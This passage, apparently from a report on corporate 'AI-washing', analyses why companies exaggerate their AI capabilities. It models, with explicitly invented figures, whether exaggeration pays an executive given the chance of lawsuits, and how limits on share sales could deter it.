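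Competition could lead a company to exaggerate to keep up with its rivals, or to keep quiet so that they learn nothing useful. Ju measured competitive pressure by comparing rivals' accumulated research spending with the company's own, and found that companies under more pressure exaggerated more. One standard deviation more pressure raised the score by about 0.8 of a group. Companies under pressure did invest more in AI, but their talk grew faster than their investment.

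The pressure might have accompanied exaggeration without causing it, so Ju also used US state tax credits for research. A credit in another state makes research cheaper for rivals there without directly affecting the company. Exaggeration also rose with the pressure created by these credits.

Enforcement therefore has to overcome a competitive reason to exaggerate, and the FactSet counts suggest that companies have not usually responded by going silent so far. They may instead exaggerate in less formal places. Wen and Guo describe firms that keep their filings cautious while promoting their AI in videos and on social media.

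Companies can also protect themselves by being vague, since courts dismiss vague praise as puffery. A company that replaces a checkable figure with a slogan is safer from lawsuits but tells investors less. Honest companies may do the same if they fear a lawsuit would be expensive even if they won.

### Does exaggeration pay?

Deterrence depends on whether the person making a claim expects to lose more than they gain:

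exaggeration pays if gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

The chance of exposure is the hardest part to estimate. Ram's *AI-washing moves from hype to liability* reports that investors filed 17 AI-related class actions in 2025, one more than Cornerstone Research counted. Suppose 2,000 listed companies made AI claims that year. Their average chance of being sued would be 0.85%. But Ju found that AI-washing lawsuits were concentrated among the companies whose talk about AI most exceeded their investment in it. If 200 of them exaggerated grossly and attracted all 17 suits, their chance would be 8.5%.

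Short sellers add little to this because they target few companies. Brendel and Ryans found that activist short sellers targeted a listed company in only 0.22% of the company-years they examined. The rate since 2010 is higher, at roughly 0.5% a year.

Now take a chief executive who owns $50 million of shares and sells $20 million of them alongside a company share offering, shortly after making an inflated claim. These figures are invented, as are those for the consequences of exposure:

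- The claim has raised the price by 1.4%, in line with Li's estimates for AI talk just before a share sale, so the executive gains $280,000.
- If the truth comes out, the shares fall 10%, and the executive's remaining $30 million of shares lose $3 million.
- Exposure also brings a one-in-three chance of losing a job worth $9 million, an expected loss of another $3 million.
- The insurer and the company pay any settlement, so it costs the executive nothing.

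| | Mild exaggeration | Gross exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Executive's gain | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Expected loss (chance × $6 million) | $51,000 | $510,000 |
| Net result | +$229,000 | −$230,000 |

Under these assumptions, exaggeration pays as long as the chance of exposure is below about 4.7%. The market would deter the worst exaggerators but not the mild ones. Even this may overstate the deterrence, because a larger exaggeration would probably also raise the price more. If the price rose 3%, the executive would gain $600,000 and come out ahead in both columns.

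Selling more shares makes exaggeration more profitable. An executive who sold all $50 million would gain $700,000 and have only their job left to lose, so even gross exaggeration would have an expected cost of $255,000. An unusually large sale adds some legal risk, because courts may treat it as evidence of intent. The table also leaves out prison, which may deter someone from inventing customers but is unlikely for someone who chooses a flattering benchmark.

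Larger settlements would not change the executive's calculation, and they change the company's only slightly. In the earlier examples, a company gained $7 million by selling new shares at an inflated price and paid $5 million of a $20 million settlement after insurance. With an 8.5% chance of being sued, the company's expected cost is $425,000, or $1.7 million without insurance. Both figures are too high because many suits are dismissed.

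A fall in the share price is a stronger deterrent, but shareholders who did not make the claim bear most of the loss. If the company is worth $5 billion, a 10% fall costs its shareholders $500 million, and an 8.5% chance of that fall is an expected loss of $42.5 million. Part of the fall only removes the amount by which the claim had inflated the price, but shareholders who plan to keep their shares would still want the chief executive not to take the risk.

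Stopping executives from selling shares early would bring their interests closer to those of shareholders. If the chief executive in the example had to keep all $50 million of shares until investors had time to check the claim, they could not gain by selling at an inflated price. Exposure would cost them $8 million instead of $6 million, and even the mild exaggeration would have an expected cost of about $68,000. A bonus tied to the short-term share price could still make exaggerating worthwhile.
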